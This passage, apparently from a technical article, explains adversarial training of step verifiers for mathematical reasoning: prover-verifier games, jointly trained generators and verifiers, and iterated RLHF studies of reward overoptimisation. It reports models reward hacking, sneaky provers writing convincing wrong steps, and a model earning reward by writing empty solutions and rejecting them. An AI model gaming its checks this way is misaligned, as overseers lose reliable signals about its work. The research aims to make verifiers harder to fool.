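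They also found the style problem described above. Most correct solutions came from the helpful prover and most incorrect ones from the sneaky prover, so a verifier could do well by telling the provers apart. By the end of the first round, a very small classifier could tell them apart almost perfectly. In the last round it did little better than chance, so the verifier had to rely on something else. When the reward instead put giving a wrong answer ahead of being convincing, the provers stayed easy to tell apart, and the verifiers did not steadily become harder to fool.

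Another version of the experiment is closer to ordinary training against a step verifier. A single prover's only reward was the verifier's score, and the researchers retrained the verifier on solutions from throughout the prover's training. Reward hacking generally began later in each round, but the retrained verifiers were only sometimes better at resisting other kinds of attack.

These experiments used known final answers as labels, so a solution with an invalid step but a correct answer counted as correct. A step verifier needs a label for each step, which is much harder to get.

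The game can also make the helpful prover less accurate. Kim and Lee avoid this by training one model to solve problems and another to rewrite its solutions for the verifier. Their system answered 56.9% of school mathematics questions correctly, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for a prover trained in the ordinary game. The sneaky version of the rewriting model needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. Kim and Lee ran only two rounds and did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

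### Updating both models together

A developer can update the verifier throughout the prover's training instead of retraining it in separate rounds. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) gives a reason: a verifier trained on poor samples from a fixed prover may learn features unrelated to correctness.

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, apply this to single steps. A generator rewrites a correct step from a mathematical solution. It earns 1 if the new step is wrong but the verifier accepts it, 0 if the verifier rejects the wrong step, and −1 if the new step is still correct. The two models, each with 8 billion parameters, take turns training for five updates at a time. Half of the steps the verifier trains on are correct ones from the original solutions, and the rest come from current and past versions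 of the generator.

The generator's errors became subtler. In a problem about rolling a die, the generator at first miscounted the odd faces and later took a plain average where the problem needed a weighted one. The researchers then used the verifier's scores to train a 12-billion-parameter model. The model scored 86.8% on a standard mathematics test, compared with 83.0% when trained with an earlier step verifier and 80.0% when trained on final answers. On a test of harder questions, the figures were 58.6%, 51.6% and 48.2%, in the same order.

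The results for guiding a search are weaker. The researchers report an average gain of 3.4 points over the earlier verifier, but an unweighted average of their scores gives a gain of about 2.3 points. All these figures measure final answers, so they don't show how many invalid steps passed the verifier.

The labels and the range of errors the generator writes both limit what the verifier can learn. A program labels each step by comparing its meaning, names, numbers and order of operations with the reference solution, so a valid step that uses a different method could get the wrong label. The verifier also missed errors that the generator probably seldom wrote, such as applying a theorem without checking its conditions. In one case, it accepted a step that applied the alternating series test to a series that did not alternate.

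Joint training can also fail in a way that separate rounds do not. *$V_1$* (2026) trains one model to write and verify solutions, using test cases to decide which are correct. Obviously wrong solutions are the easiest to verify, so the model can earn reward by writing empty ones and correctly rejecting them. To prevent this, *$V_1$* trains the verifier only on pairs that contain at least one correct solution. With this rule, joint training produced better solutions than ordinary reinforcement learning.

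### Whether the loop converges

It is natural to hope that each round will close some gaps until none are left. To see what the loop can achieve, let $j$ be the judge's label for a step, alongside the verifier's score $v$ and the true label $y$. The average amount by which the verifier overrates steps then splits into two parts:

$$E[v-y] = E[v-j] + E[j-y].$$

Retraining can shrink the first term, the verifier's disagreement with the judge, but not the second, the judge's own errors. If the judge accepts an invalid step, the step enters the training data labeled valid, and the verifier learns to pass similar steps. The prover can then gain reward by writing steps that fool the judge.

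A few rounds of retraining may not be enough, even when the judge is right by definition. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. The researchers replaced the people with a 7-billion-parameter model and treated its preferences as the truth. In each of four rounds, this model compared new answers from a small language model. The researchers then retrained a much smaller reward model on these comparisons and trained the language model against it.

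The gap between the reward and the true score narrowed with each round. Most of the benefit came in the first three rounds, and some reward hacking remained after the fourth. The reward model became less reliable again whenever the language model's answers differed greatly from those in the latest training data.

The design of the loop made a large difference:

- Old data: Keeping all the comparisons from earlier rounds worked best. Using only the newest ones, or a fixed-size sample from every round, gave worse results.
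- Old reward models: Averaging the reward models from all rounds was no better than using the latest one, at least when the models were small.
- The language model: Restarting it from its original weights each round was the most reliable choice. When the researchers continued from the previous round's weights, it often could not recover from earlier reward hacking.

For a step verifier, this suggests keeping every labelled step and restarting the prover each round. Kim and Lee also keep old data but give each round twice the weight of the one before, so after three rounds the newest makes up four-sevenths of the mixture. This weighting emphasizes the verifier's current weaknesses while still training it on old ones.

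If the current prover stops finding invalid steps that pass, that doesn't show the loop has finished. Its writing may have become too uniform, and another prover might find such steps easily. A fair test is to freeze the new verifier and train another prover against it from scratch, preferably one from a different model family, on target claims that no earlier round used. Nie and colleagues did something similar by reserving some workers' examples for testing. RoBERTa scored 49.7% on these examples, compared with 53.7% on the full test. The four-point gap suggests that the classifier had learned some of the other workers' habits, though Nie and colleagues call such differences negligible.

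Experts should label the fresh prover's passing steps, because the training judge would miss the errors it shares with the verifier. If they find no invalid steps in a random sample of 300, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of that prover's passing steps are invalid. The sample should come from late in training, when the prover has had time to find weaknesses. If the experts find invalid steps, the developer can retrain the verifier on them in the next round, but the next test will need another new prover.
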